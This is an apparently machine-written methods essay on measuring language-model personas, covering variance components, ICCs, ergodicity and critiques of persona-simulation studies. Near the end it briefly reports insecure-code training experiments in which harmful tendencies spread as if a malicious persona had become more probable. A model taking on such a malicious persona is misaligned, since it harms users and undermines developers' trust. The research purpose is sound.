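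A change in behaviour outside the questionnaire doesn't by itself show a real state change, because a model complying with an instruction can change its other behaviour too. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, the researchers told GPT-4 to mimic either an anxious or a non-anxious state in chats with people, without giving it anything to be anxious about. The anxious version wrote more negative messages (a difference of 1.6 standard deviations) and far fewer positive ones (2.9 standard deviations).

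Several comparisons would make compliance a less plausible explanation:

- Leave out any instruction to react. If the score rises only when the prompt tells the model to immerse itself, the instruction is responsible.
- Compare the state and trait scales. A frightening story should mainly raise the state score, whereas a model that has begun to play an anxious character should score higher on both.
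- Change the subject before the test. If the effect disappears after a few messages about grammar, it was at least temporary, although a model that has lost track of its instructions would look the same.
- Use a task that has no obvious connection with anxiety, such as summarising a neutral report, and compare the wording with summaries written after a neutral text.

None of these is decisive, because a model trained on many descriptions of how frightened people behave could reproduce the whole pattern. But if the change appears without an instruction, extends to unrelated tasks and fades with time, an assessor can predict the persona's behaviour better by treating the change as a state.

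### Appropriate adaptation and unwanted instability

Han and colleagues argue that the variation in their study was adaptation, because the changes were coherent and suited the goals of each setting. They compare it to the way people's behaviour depends on the situation. Their evidence for coherence is that the tone was tense in the dispute and positive in the ice-breaking chat. This contrast shows that the agents responded to the task, but almost any competent writer of dialogue would produce it. It doesn't show that a persona's way of responding was stable. The researchers leave open whether the changes serve the same function as they do in people.

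Kovač and colleagues set a clearer standard by choosing conversation topics that should not affect a model's values, such as chess and grammar, so any change in values between them is unwanted. They also point out that whether values should stay stable across persona prompts depends on what the model is used for. A simulated population is useful only if its members differ, while a developer may want an assistant to keep its values even when a user asks it to play someone else.

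An assessor can combine the two approaches by writing down, before the study, which scores each situation should change and in which direction. The study should also include a few situations that ought to have no effect. Suppose the nurse's agreeableness varies by 0.2 points between conversations about chess, grammar and poetry but falls by 0.8 after a quarrel. The 0.2 is unwanted instability, and most of the 0.8 is a response to the quarrel. If the nurse's openness to experience also fell by 0.8 and the assessor had not predicted it, that change would need an explanation.

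A predictable response should also recur. If a second quarrel, on another subject and with different wording, again lowers the nurse's agreeableness by about 0.8 and the examiner's by about 1.2, the difference between them is a regular feature of the two personas. If it instead lowers the nurse's score by 1.3 and the examiner's by 0.7, the average drop is still 1.0, but the individual reactions were specific to each conversation.

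## Dividing the variance between and within personas

An assessor who has tested several personas in the same situations can calculate how much of the variation in their scores comes from each source. The calculation starts from the law of total variance, which holds for any set of scores:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *P*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *P*)]

Here *Y* is the trait score and *P* is the persona. The first term on the right is the variance of the personas' average scores (between-persona variance). The second is the variance of the scores within each persona, averaged over personas (within-persona variance).

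Suppose an assessor measures the agreeableness of the default assistant, a strict examiner and a party host, each after small talk, after a quarrel and after the user shares good news. The assessor measures each combination twice, and one score is 0.2 points above the average in the table while the other is 0.2 points below it. The numbers are invented.

| | Small talk | Quarrel | Good news | Average |
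|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Examiner | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Host | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The 18 scores have a variance of 0.771. The personas' averages have a variance of 0.607, and the variance within a persona is 0.164 on average, so 79% of the variance lies between personas.

This division describes the 18 scores exactly, but the within-persona part doesn't distinguish a response to the quarrel from sampling noise. Noise also inflates the variance between the personas' averages.

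### Estimating the components

To separate the sources, the assessor writes each score as a sum:

score = mean + persona + situation + interaction + error

The examiner's higher score after the good news was 2.4. The overall mean is 3.5. The examiner's average is 1.1 below it, and the average after good news is 0.2 above it, so adding these two effects to the mean gives 2.6. The examiner's actual average after good news is 2.2, which makes the interaction −0.4. It is negative because good news made the examiner colder than small talk did, while it made the other two personas warmer. The score of 2.4 is 0.2 above the examiner's average after good news, and this difference between repeats is the error. The full sum is 2.4 = 3.5 − 1.1 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2.

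For each source, the assessor squares these effects, adds the squares over all 18 scores and divides the sum by the degrees of freedom to get the source's mean square. The degrees of freedom are the number of effects that can vary independently. Three persona effects have two degrees of freedom because they must sum to zero.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What the mean square estimates |
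|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 10.92 | 2 | 5.46 | error + 2 × interaction + 6 × persona |
| Situation | 1.44 | 2 | 0.72 | error + 2 × interaction + 6 × situation |
| Interaction | 0.80 | 4 | 0.20 | error + 2 × interaction |
| Error | 0.72 | 9 | 0.08 | error |

The words in the last column stand for the variance components, the variances that the assessor wants to know. The 2 is the number of repeats per cell, and the 6 is the number of scores for each persona and each situation. Working up from the bottom of the table gives:

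- error = 0.080
- interaction = (0.20 − 0.08)/2 = 0.060
- situation = (0.72 − 0.20)/6 = 0.087
- persona = (5.46 − 0.20)/6 = 0.877

The variance components add up to 1.103. Persona accounts for 79% of the total, situation for 8%, interaction for 5% and error for 7%. The ICC for a single score from a random situation is therefore 0.79.

Other uses of the scores require a different ICC. If the assessor compares the personas after the same conversation, the shift they all share cancels out, and the ICC is 0.877/(0.877 + 0.060 + 0.080) = 0.86. If the assessor compares averages over all six scores, the interaction variance is divided by three and the error variance by six, which gives an ICC of 0.96. A published ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which of these they calculated.

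A study with several wordings needs additional terms for wording and its interactions. The shares also depend on which terms are included. For example, Schwager and colleagues' artifact share compares persona with four wording components and includes no situations.

### Leaving out the examiner

Now suppose the assessor had tested only the assistant and the host.

| Component | All three personas | Without the examiner |
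|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.877 (79%) | 0 (0%) |
| Situation | 0.087 (8%) | 0.200 (71%) |
| Interaction | 0.060 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Error | 0.080 (7%) | 0.080 (29%) |

The persona component falls from 79% of the variance to zero, although the model and the remaining scores are the same. The formula gives −0.002 for persona and −0.020 for the interaction, but a variance can't be negative, so the assessor sets both to zero. A negative estimate means that the averages differ by less than one would expect from the other sources alone, but it doesn't prove that the two personas are equally agreeable.

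The share therefore depends on both the model and the chosen set of personas. This is easier to see when the components are published alongside the percentages. The error component is 0.080 in both columns, but its share nearly quadruples because the total falls from 1.103 to 0.280. The components can also change with the set of personas. The situation component more than doubles without the examiner, because the assistant and the host react to the conversations in much the same way and the examiner does not.

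The estimates are also very imprecise with so few personas. If the three were a random sample from a normally distributed population of personas, a 95% confidence interval for the persona component would run from about 0.2 to 36, even ignoring the uncertainty in the interaction. With ten personas and the same mean squares, it would run from 0.4 to 3.0. More repeats would hardly narrow the interval, which applies only if the personas are a random factor. The situation component is also imprecise because it is estimated from only three situations.

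### Why one study finds 92% and another 14%

The examiner's effect helps explain why published figures differ so much. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports. Three judge models also rated each persona's symptoms from its account of a typical working day, without seeing the persona prompt. On a sample of 20 accounts, the judges' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

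| Source | Self-report | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Language model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Format of the persona prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

On the scale from 0 to 36, the personas with low and high symptoms rated themselves at 1.2 and 29.0 on average, so the set covered most of the scale. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the share of variance that persona would have explained with only two of the personas. For instance, the default assistant averaged 14.7 (SD 4.45) and the moderate persona 18.5 (SD 3.99). If both count equally, the variance between them is the square of half the gap, or 3.6, and the average variance within them is 17.9, so persona would explain 17% of the total.

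| Personas in the comparison | Share between personas, self-report | Share between personas, observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 98% | 95% |
| Moderate and high | 71% | 31% |
| Default and moderate | 17% | 84% |

In the last row, only the judges saw a large difference between the two personas, so the share depends on the measuring instrument as well as the personas.

Two features of the study raised the share further. First, in its prompt, the high persona frequently loses focus, forgets appointments and interrupts others, and the questionnaire covers the same kinds of symptoms, so a model can get the expected score by restating its prompt. Second, the first experiment used a single task, so differences between situations could not add to the total variance.

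The researchers interpret the 6.8% residual as variation between conversations under identical conditions. But it also contains interactions, such as differences in how the language models play each persona. For example, the moderate and high personas were 13.7 points apart in Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-reports but only 6.5 points apart in GPT OSS's. The scores may therefore be even more repeatable than the residual suggests.

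*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, by some of the same researchers, used a similar protocol and got a very different result. Six models played five patients based on published cases, with persona prompts that varied in detail. The choice of model accounted for 49% of the variance in self-reported symptoms, the patient for 14%, and the amount of detail for 1%. The remaining 35% was residual.

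These personas had much more in common, since all five had an eating disorder. The real patients' scores still ranged from 2.64 to 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 6. But when the models had the full case descriptions, the average scores they gave the five patients ranged only from 4.92 to 5.48. Sampling noise was not the reason for the small persona share, since the standard deviation between repeats was only about 2 to 4% of the average score for five of the six models.

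The 14% also depends on pooling six models. If we leave out the variance between models, the patient accounts for 14 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 28%. The share also differs between parts of the questionnaire, so two personas can be easy to tell apart on one trait and almost identical on another. The patient explained 47% of the variance in dietary restraint but only 3% in concern about body shape, because the models gave nearly every patient close to the maximum score for body shape.

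### Self-reports that hold while observer ratings fall

In their second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues put the ADHD personas through 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner that asked simple questions and offered no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the persona rated itself and the judges rated everything it had said so far.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
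|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Default | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Persona accounted for 90.8% of the variance in self-reports and 80.3% in observer ratings. The turn at which the assessment took place accounted for none of the variance in self-reports and 1.3% in observer ratings.

The 1.3% understates the decline because it covers only the change that all personas shared, and the low persona had almost no symptoms to lose. The difference between the high and low personas shrank by about a fifth, from 17.4 to 13.7 points. This is an interaction between persona and turn, and most of it went into the residual because the researchers' equation has no term for it.

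It isn't clear why the ratings fell. The researchers suggest that the conversation may have moved to topics where the symptoms don't show, that the neutral partner gave the personas little to react to, or that the judges averaged over a longer text. The judges also agreed less with each other as the conversations went on. The size of the decline varied between models. For the high persona, ratings fell by 5.5 points in GPT 5.1, but by 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 in Gemini 3 Pro.

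The steady self-reports are easier to explain because the persona prompt was still available to the model at turn 18. The questionnaire may therefore measure how well the model can restate its instructions, while the judges measure how it behaves. An assessor who used only questionnaires would have concluded that the personas did not change.

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, the judges rated each third of the conversation separately, so they couldn't average over the whole text. Ratings of GPT 5.4's personas again fell as the conversation went on, but ratings of Gemini's and DeepSeek's personas rose. Personas therefore don't always fade, and the judges' averaging can't explain every case in which they do.

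### How much people vary

Compared with these figures, a much larger share of the variance in people's behaviour lies within persons. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* puts the ICCs in Fleeson's work at about 0.20 to 0.40 for the Big Five, so about 60 to 80% of the variance in momentary behaviour lay within persons.

The same paper reports a similar figure for text. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, the researchers took three posts from different forums and extracted features such as emotional words. GPT-4o then used these features to answer psychological questionnaires as the writer of each post might have. Across 26 traits, values and attitudes, about 74% of the variance (including measurement noise) lay within users and 26% between them.

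The estimate that 26% of the variance lies between users is almost certainly too high. Suppose users don't differ at all and post scores have a variance of 1. The average of three posts per user will still have a variance of 1/3 across users. If we mistake this for real differences between users, their apparent share is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 25%. The researchers acknowledge that sampling error inflates their figure. Harry and Feng corrected for this error in the Big Five scores from the same posts, and the share between users fell to about 1%.

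This also weakens the original paper's argument that, because the ICC was nearly the same for all 26 scales, noise could not explain the result. If the scores were mostly noise, every scale would have an ICC close to 25%.

The researchers scored every post with two methods, and the two scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, so much of the variation within users is probably measurement error. It would therefore be just as wrong to conclude that 99% of personality depends on the situation. Some of the variation does seem meaningful, since posts in a personal finance forum scored higher on security and achievement. Fleeson's figures are a better benchmark because people rated their own behaviour many times over several weeks.

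Even so, the gap between the 92.3% from the ADHD study and Fleeson's 20 to 40% is weak evidence that models are more consistent than people. Fleeson's participants were ordinary people in varied daily situations, whereas the ADHD personas were extreme by design and all described a working day. A fair comparison would need personas that differ about as much as people do, a similar range of situations, and questions about current behaviour.

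Harry and Feng came closer to this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 play the same Reddit users. They described each user by values, motives and attitudes to risk, and left out the Big Five scores that the simulation was supposed to reproduce. They then compared three kinds of prompt:

| | Share of Big Five variance between persons |
|---|---|
| Real users | 1% |
| Fixed profile | 91% |
| Fixed profile and the name of the forum | 80% |
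| Identity chosen to suit the user and the forum | 29% |

The third kind of prompt used a separate step to choose one of several identities, such as "Quiet Withdrawn", for each user and forum. It came closest to the real figure on all five traits, but the size of the gap varied widely. The estimate for extraversion was 2%, the same as among the real users, while the estimate for agreeableness was 57%, compared with 1% among the real users. A negative estimate for neuroticism (−25%) also lowers the average.

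The difference between 1% and 91% exaggerates how rigid the simulated people are. Only the second kind of prompt added the forum's name to the profile. The first gave the model no information about the situation, so the variation within a person was presumably just sampling noise. The model also gave its ratings directly, while the real users' scores came from a noisy analysis of their posts, which lowers the share of variance between persons.

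### Reactions that belong to one person

Harry and Feng are mainly interested in the interaction term. A simulated population could have the right amount of variance within persons and still be unrealistic, if everyone in it reacted to each situation in the same way. They calculate the interaction as in the three-persona example, by taking a score, subtracting the person's average and the situation's average, and adding back the overall average. Then they divide it in two:

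*R* = *m* + Δ

*R* is a real person's interaction in a given situation. One could predict part of it, *m*, from the situation and the person's general type and demographics, and Δ is the rest.

For example, suppose Mara's profile describes a sociable 34-year-old accountant, and people of this type tend to become livelier at weddings. That shift belongs to *m*, and a model can reproduce it from the profile. But Mara herself goes quiet at weddings, which can't be inferred from her profile. Her Δ is the difference between her shift and the typical one.

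Harry and Feng prove that a simulation with fixed profiles can't reproduce Δ, however capable the model is. A simulated person's behavior can depend only on the profile, the situation and random noise, because the model receives nothing else. If neither the profile nor the situation carries information about Δ, the simulated interaction has zero covariance with Δ. A simulated Mara might still behave oddly at weddings, but she would match the real Mara's behavior there only by chance.

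The second step relies on two main assumptions:

- Once we know a person's type and demographics, the profile tells us nothing more about Δ. This is plausible for a short list of attributes. It is less plausible for a long interview, in which Mara might mention that she hates weddings.
- Once we know the type and demographics, the situations in which we observe the person tell us nothing more about Δ either. This is plausible if an experimenter assigns the situations at random, but not if people choose them. Mara may avoid weddings.

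The proof also requires the profile and the situation to be independent once type, demographics and Δ are known.

An obvious objection is that the proof assumes its conclusion, since a profile without information about Δ can hardly help a model reproduce it. Harry and Feng reply that the result rules out the common hope that larger models or longer profiles will close the gap. But a longer profile could close the gap by including the missing information, and then the first assumption would be false and the proof would no longer apply.

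They therefore add a bound for cases where the assumptions hold only approximately. If the profile and the situation reveal small amounts of information *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ about Δ, and neither Δ nor the simulated interaction can exceed *M* points in either direction, then

|covariance| ≤ 4*M*² √((*ε*₁ + *ε*₂)/2)

The bound is loose, so a small leak could still permit a substantial match. For example, with *M* = 1 and a total information leak of 0.02 nats, it allows a covariance of up to 0.4, out of a maximum of 1.

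The proof also seems to apply to the alternative that Harry and Feng propose. Their design gives each person stable attributes and a set of possible identities, and a rule chooses one identity based on the situation. If we count the attributes and the set as part of the profile, since both stay the same across situations, the rule depends only on the profile and the situation. By Harry and Feng's own definition, a system with this extra step still counts as a fixed-profile system. The important question is then whether the stored information describes how this particular person reacts in particular situations, and a fixed profile could contain that information too.

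The proof is less of an obstacle to studying personas for their own sake, because there is no real person to match. It doesn't show that fixed personas lack interactions, and a fixed prompt could produce the examiner's interaction of −0.4 after good news.

### Two weak tests

Harry and Feng used the Reddit data to test whether each kind of prompt reproduced Δ. The correlation between simulated and real deviations was 0.026 with the fixed profile, 0.025 when the prompt also named the forum and 0.004 with the chosen identities. The first two values are what we would expect from the proof. But the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so we can't conclude from it that any prompt was better than the others. The real deviations are also so noisy that even a perfect simulation would correlate with them at well below 1.

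The other test used a published survey in which 829 Black adults in the United States each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. Relative to an advertisement about contributing to science, people with high or low trust in the healthcare system rated an advertisement about blood pressure less favourably than people with neutral trust did. The three ratings and two levels of trust give six interaction effects, all negative.

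Among 6,632 simulated respondents, those with a fixed profile reproduced the direction of five of the six effects. Adding one sentence about the advertisement's theme reduced that number to zero. The design with chosen identities reproduced two, fewer than the three expected from guessing. It made trusting respondents more favourable overall, with average ratings of the advertisements' appeal rising from 2.4 at the lowest level of trust to 3.4 at the highest. But its rule made distrust matter equally for every advertisement, so it could not produce an interaction between distrust and the advertisement shown.

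The drop from five to zero also shows how fragile an interaction can be when it depends on one cell. Harry and Feng measured all six effects relative to people with neutral trust who saw the science advertisement. That group's average appeal rating was 3.09 without the extra sentence and 3.49 with it, and a higher baseline shifts every interaction effect on that rating in the same direction. An assessor who compares every result with the default assistant after small talk runs the same risk. Calculating interactions from the averages of whole rows and columns, as in the three-persona example, makes the result depend much less on any single cell.

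## Checking whether traits correlate the same way between and within personas

Variance components show how much each trait varies, but not which traits vary together. Traits that correlate across personas may not change together within one persona. For example, even if a model's agreeable personas also tend to be conscientious, a developer can't assume that anything which makes the assistant less agreeable will make it less conscientious too.

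For example, faster typists often make fewer errors than slower ones because they are more skilled, but each typist makes more errors when hurrying. Speed and errors therefore correlate negatively between typists and positively within each typist, so the correlation between typists can't be used to predict what happens when a beginner types faster.

### Ergodicity

Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that psychologists can't assume that correlations between people match correlations within one person. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015), he explains the argument with a "data box", a cube of scores with one axis for persons, one for variables and one for occasions. One slice of the cube contains many people's scores on a single occasion, and another contains one person's scores on many occasions. Psychologists mostly analyse the first kind of slice,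 but they often draw conclusions about the second.

A process is ergodic if both slices have the same statistics. For normally distributed scores, this requires two conditions:

- The process is stationary. Its average stays constant, it has no cycles, and the relation between two scores depends only on how far apart in time they are.
- The process is homogeneous, which means that every individual follows exactly the same statistical model.

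Homogeneity requires people to have the same averages as well as the same reactions. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, describe an imaginary researcher who finds that a drink reduces anxiety by the same amount for everyone in a diary study. He then surveys a large group on a single evening and finds that the people who drank more are more anxious. Everyone reacts to alcohol in the same way, but the heavier drinkers are more anxious on average, and that difference is enough to reverse the correlation.

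Personas violate homogeneity by design, because an assessor compares them to see how their averages differ. It is therefore more useful to check whether traits correlate the same way between and within personas, which doesn't require equal averages.

The assessor can partly control stationarity. A model's weights don't change during a test, but its personas can drift, as the characters in Kovač and colleagues' study did when their conversations grew longer. If the assessor puts each situation in a separate copy of the conversation, one situation can't affect the next.

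Without ergodicity, neither correlation can substitute for the other, though the two may still agree. For example, extraversion and happiness went together both between and within the students that Fleeson and colleagues studied.

### Evidence from people

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared the distributions of correlations within and between people in six samples of 87 to 94 people who had answered the same questions many times. They found two to four times as much variance around the expected value in individuals as in groups.

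*Person, Population, Mechanism* highlights their result for fear and avoidance. Between people, the correlations were always positive, so more fearful people avoided situations more. Within people, the correlations varied much more. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

Some of this extra spread may be due to chance. Successive reports from one person tend to resemble each other, so 90 reports from one person contain less independent information than reports from 90 people. But *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes similar differences in a study of 30 individuals. Although depressed people have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, the link between mood and cortisol in that study differed greatly from person to person.

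### Calculating the two matrices

A correlation matrix lists the correlation for every pair of traits. The between-persona matrix uses each persona's average scores. For the within-persona matrix, the assessor subtracts a persona's average for each trait from its scores on that trait, then correlates the differences.

Suppose an assessor measures the agreeableness (first number) and conscientiousness (second number) of three personas in three situations. The numbers are invented.

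| | Small talk | Ordinary task | Urgent deadline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.5, 4.0 | 4.2, 4.1 | 3.9, 4.5 | 4.2, 4.2 |
| Comedian | 4.0, 2.9 | 3.7, 3.3 | 3.1, 3.7 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Con artist | 2.9, 2.9 | 2.7, 2.9 | 2.5, 3.2 | 2.7, 3.0 |

Personas that are more agreeable on average are also more conscientious, and the three pairs of averages correlate at 0.92. To get the within-persona correlation, the assessor subtracts each persona's average on each trait from its scores. For example, the nurse's scores under a deadline become −0.3 for agreeableness and +0.3 for conscientiousness. The nine pairs of deviations correlate at −0.96, because the deadline made every persona more conscientious and less agreeable.

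The correlation across the nine original pairs of scores is 0.60, which measures neither how the traits correlate between personas nor how they correlate within a persona across situations. With more personas and fewer situations, it would have been closer to 0.92.

With five traits, each matrix contains ten correlations. The assessor should also calculate a separate within-persona matrix for each persona, since pooling the deviations can hide opposite patterns. In an example Hamaker and Schuurman base on a study of schoolchildren, some children put in more effort after feeling in control of a task, while others relaxed and put in less. Pooling their data could give a correlation near zero even though feeling in control was related to effort in both groups.

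### How many personas and situations

Correlations need many more observations than averages do. If an assessor finds a correlation of 0.5, the usual approximation for normally distributed scores gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Number of independent observations | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

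The between-persona matrix has one observation per persona, while the within-persona matrix for a single persona has one per situation. Pooling ten personas over six situations doesn't give 60 independent observations if all ten react to a deadline in much the same way.

The layout with 10 personas and 6 situations is therefore too small for this purpose. With the same 1,200 questionnaires, an assessor could test 30 personas in 20 situations, using two wordings and running each combination once. That would distinguish a strong positive correlation from a strong negative one, but not a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3. A factor analysis of individual items, which looks for groups of items that vary together, needs even more data. Ten personas can differ in at most nine independent ways, which is too few to work out how 44 items are related.

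### Distortion by noise and wording

Sampling noise weakens both sets of correlations, but usually the within-persona ones more. The observed correlation is approximately

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of trait 1 × reliability of trait 2)

Reliability is the share of the variance that isn't noise. Suppose a persona's true agreeableness and conscientiousness each vary between situations with a standard deviation of 0.3, and noise adds a standard deviation of 0.32. The reliability of each is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10) = 0.47, and a true correlation of −0.6 is observed as −0.28. Averaging five repeats raises the reliability to 0.82 and the observed correlation to −0.49. Average scores usually vary more between personas than one persona's scores vary between situations, and they contain less noise, so noise weakens their correlations less. An assessor who ignores this difference in reliability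 may conclude that traits are more closely linked between personas than within them when they aren't.

Within-persona variation can also affect the between-persona matrix. Even if all personas had the same true trait levels, their measured averages would differ a little because of noise and persona-specific reactions to contexts. The correlations between traits in these averages would then resemble the within-persona correlations, and the assessor might mistakenly conclude that the traits are linked in the same way at both levels. As with variances, the assessor can correct for this by estimating the covariance due to persona-context interactions and noise, then subtracting its contribution from the covariance of the averages.

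Questionnaire wording alone can create correlations between trait scores. According to Ye and colleagues, recent models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. If one version of the questionnaire pulls all answers towards the middle of the scale, openness and agreeableness scores fall together and neuroticism scores rise. The model's good traits would seem to have weakened together, although only the format had changed. Reverse-keyed items don't prevent this, because they correct for a shift towards one end of the scale, not towards the middle.

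A simple remedy is to correlate agreeableness under one wording with conscientiousness under another, using separate runs. Random errors in the two scores are then independent, and a quirk of one wording can't affect both. Using several versions of each persona prompt similarly guards against quirks in the prompt's wording.

Question order can matter even more for correlations than for averages. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, had GPT-4o answer a 50-item questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, and examined both the Big Five scores and the correlation patterns within a run. Performance based on the trait scores dropped by 21% when the order was random. Performance based on the correlation patterns dropped by 42% when the orders didn't match, but recovered to 84% when the personas shared an order, compared with 76% for the trait scores. (The percentages presumably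 refer to how well each kind of data distinguished the personas.)

Yuan concludes that the correlation patterns depend on the order of the questions and aren't intrinsic to a persona. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and two closely related personas, but guarding against order effects takes little effort. Assessors should give every persona the same set of orders and check whether the correlations persist in an order outside that set.

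### Whether the items keep their meaning

Even an accurate correlation is hard to interpret if the items measure something different in each persona. A comedian might agree with "Is sometimes rude to others" because teasing is part of the act, while a nurse with the same underlying agreeableness might not. Psychologists call the absence of such differences measurement invariance:

*f*(*Y* | *Z*, *X*) = *f*(*Y* | *Z*)

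*Y* is the answer, *Z* the level of the trait and *X* the persona or situation. The equation requires that once we know the trait level, also knowing the persona or situation doesn't help predict the answer. In practice, researchers test whether each item has the same baseline, the same amount of noise and the same strength of association with the trait (its factor loading) in every group or on every occasion.

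Measurement invariance is a weaker condition than ergodicity. It makes scores comparable, but agreeableness and conscientiousness could still correlate positively between personas and negatively within them.

Molenaar considers it too strict to require constant loadings when studying changes within one individual. His example is a group of radar stations tracking several aeroplanes. In the statistical model, each plane is a factor, and the strength of its signal at each station is a loading. The loadings change as the planes move, even though the planes are still the same. Similarly, a changed loading in a persona doesn't prove that the trait has changed its meaning, but it is a reason to look more closely at the item.

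### Why studies of models disagree

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, is often cited as evidence that some models' personality scores are reliable and valid. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, concluded that the traits measured by human questionnaires may not exist in models. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, but the disagreement still matters because the two groups analysed different kinds of variation.

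Serapio-García and colleagues built a population out of prompts. They combined 50 short biographies ("I like to garden. I like photography...") with five instructions and five answer formats to get 1,250 profiles per model. They then measured reliability with several statistics, including Cronbach's alpha:

*α* = (*k*/(*k* − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here *k* is the number of items. Alpha is high when items rise and fall together from one profile to the next. In Flan-PaLM 62B, a model trained to follow instructions, all the reliability statistics averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. In the version without that training, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

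A high alpha in this population doesn't guarantee a high one within a single persona. For nine items with equal variances and an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 0.90. If the same items correlate at only 0.1 across one persona's situations, alpha is 0.50. The questionnaire would then be good for comparing personas but poor for tracking one persona's reactions.

The 1,250 profiles also combine variation between biographies with variation between wordings, since each biography appears with 25 wordings. Averaging over the wordings would give a between-persona matrix based on 50 biographies, and the deviations from those averages would show how wording affects the traits. Neither would show how traits change together between situations, because the study didn't vary the situation.

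Serapio-García and colleagues also gave each profile a second personality questionnaire. GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. Their published figures imply that its scores for different traits correlated at about 0.42 on average, ignoring the sign. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the values were 0.84 and 0.56. The traits were far from independent, but the pooled data can't show how much of the correlation between traits came from the biographies and how much from the wording.

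Peereboom and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 365 people and to GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4. Each model answered them about 400 times, always with the same prompt, which assigned no persona. The first questionnaire measures six traits, including honesty-humility, and the second measures four "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

In GPT-3.5 Turbo and the older GPT-4, the first factor from the personality questionnaire consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they belonged to. The newer GPT-4 answered some items the same way every time, which made a factor analysis impossible. Correlations between honesty-humility and the dark traits ranged from −0.57 to −0.33 in people and from −0.24 to −0.22 in the older GPT-4, but from 0.40 to 0.41 in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

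The factor of reverse-keyed items is a serious warning, and it fits Meyer and colleagues' later finding that response bias explains much of the difference between models. But the comparison with people is less informative than it seems. The human correlations show how people differ from each other, but the models' prompt never changed, so their correlations show how sampling noise and temperature affected the answers rather than how personas differ. A closer human equivalent would be one person answering the questionnaire 400 times with no memory of earlier attempts.

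Varying the temperature could also have created correlations. The researchers drew a temperature between 0 and 1 for each run, and higher temperatures pull average scores towards the midpoint. In a model that normally scores high on honesty and low on sadism, a higher temperature therefore lowers the honesty score and raises the sadism score. GPT-4's weak negative correlations could arise this way without any link between the traits. The researchers repeated the factor analysis at fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure, so varying the temperature doesn't explain the lack of structure.

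Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a model is like a population. They argue that even if it is more like an individual, they would still expect honesty-humility and the dark traits to correlate as they do in people. But this expectation relies on ergodicity, the assumption that traits correlate within one individual over time as they do across a population. The study shows that repeated answers to one prompt don't reproduce the human trait structure, but leaves open whether answers from a model's different personas do.

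### Predicting the effect of a new context or more training

Generalizing trait correlations from people to a model requires two assumptions. The first is that traits that correlate across people also correlate across a model's personas. The second is that these traits change together when the model's context or training changes.

Some evidence supports the first step. In the population built by Serapio-García and colleagues, agreeableness correlated with low aggression and extraversion with positive emotions in the larger instruction-trained models, as they do in people. But these correlations come from questionnaires, and a model can learn from text how an agreeable person would describe their temper without behaving that way in a dispute.

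Whether the second step works depends on how the change happens. Suppose the nurse, the comedian and the con artist are equally probable at first, and training on examples of sabotage changes their probabilities to 10%, 30% and 60%. Average agreeableness falls from 3.50 to 3.12 and average conscientiousness from 3.50 to 3.21, although no persona has changed. An urgent deadline that doesn't change the probabilities also lowers average agreeableness, to 3.17, but raises average conscientiousness to 3.80.

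The between-persona correlation predicts the direction of the first change but gets the second wrong. In general, if only the personas' probabilities change, the change in the average of a trait *b* is

change in average = Cov(*w*, *b*)

Here *w* is a persona's new probability divided by its old one, and the covariance is across personas, weighted by their old probabilities. Training that favours less agreeable personas therefore also lowers the average of any other trait that is lower in the personas it favours. Changes within personas aren't tied to the differences between personas in this way.

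The insecure-code experiments are the best evidence for the first mechanism, because harmful tendencies spread as if training had made a malicious persona more probable. They didn't spread when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, so the link between good traits doesn't hold for all training on the same behaviour.

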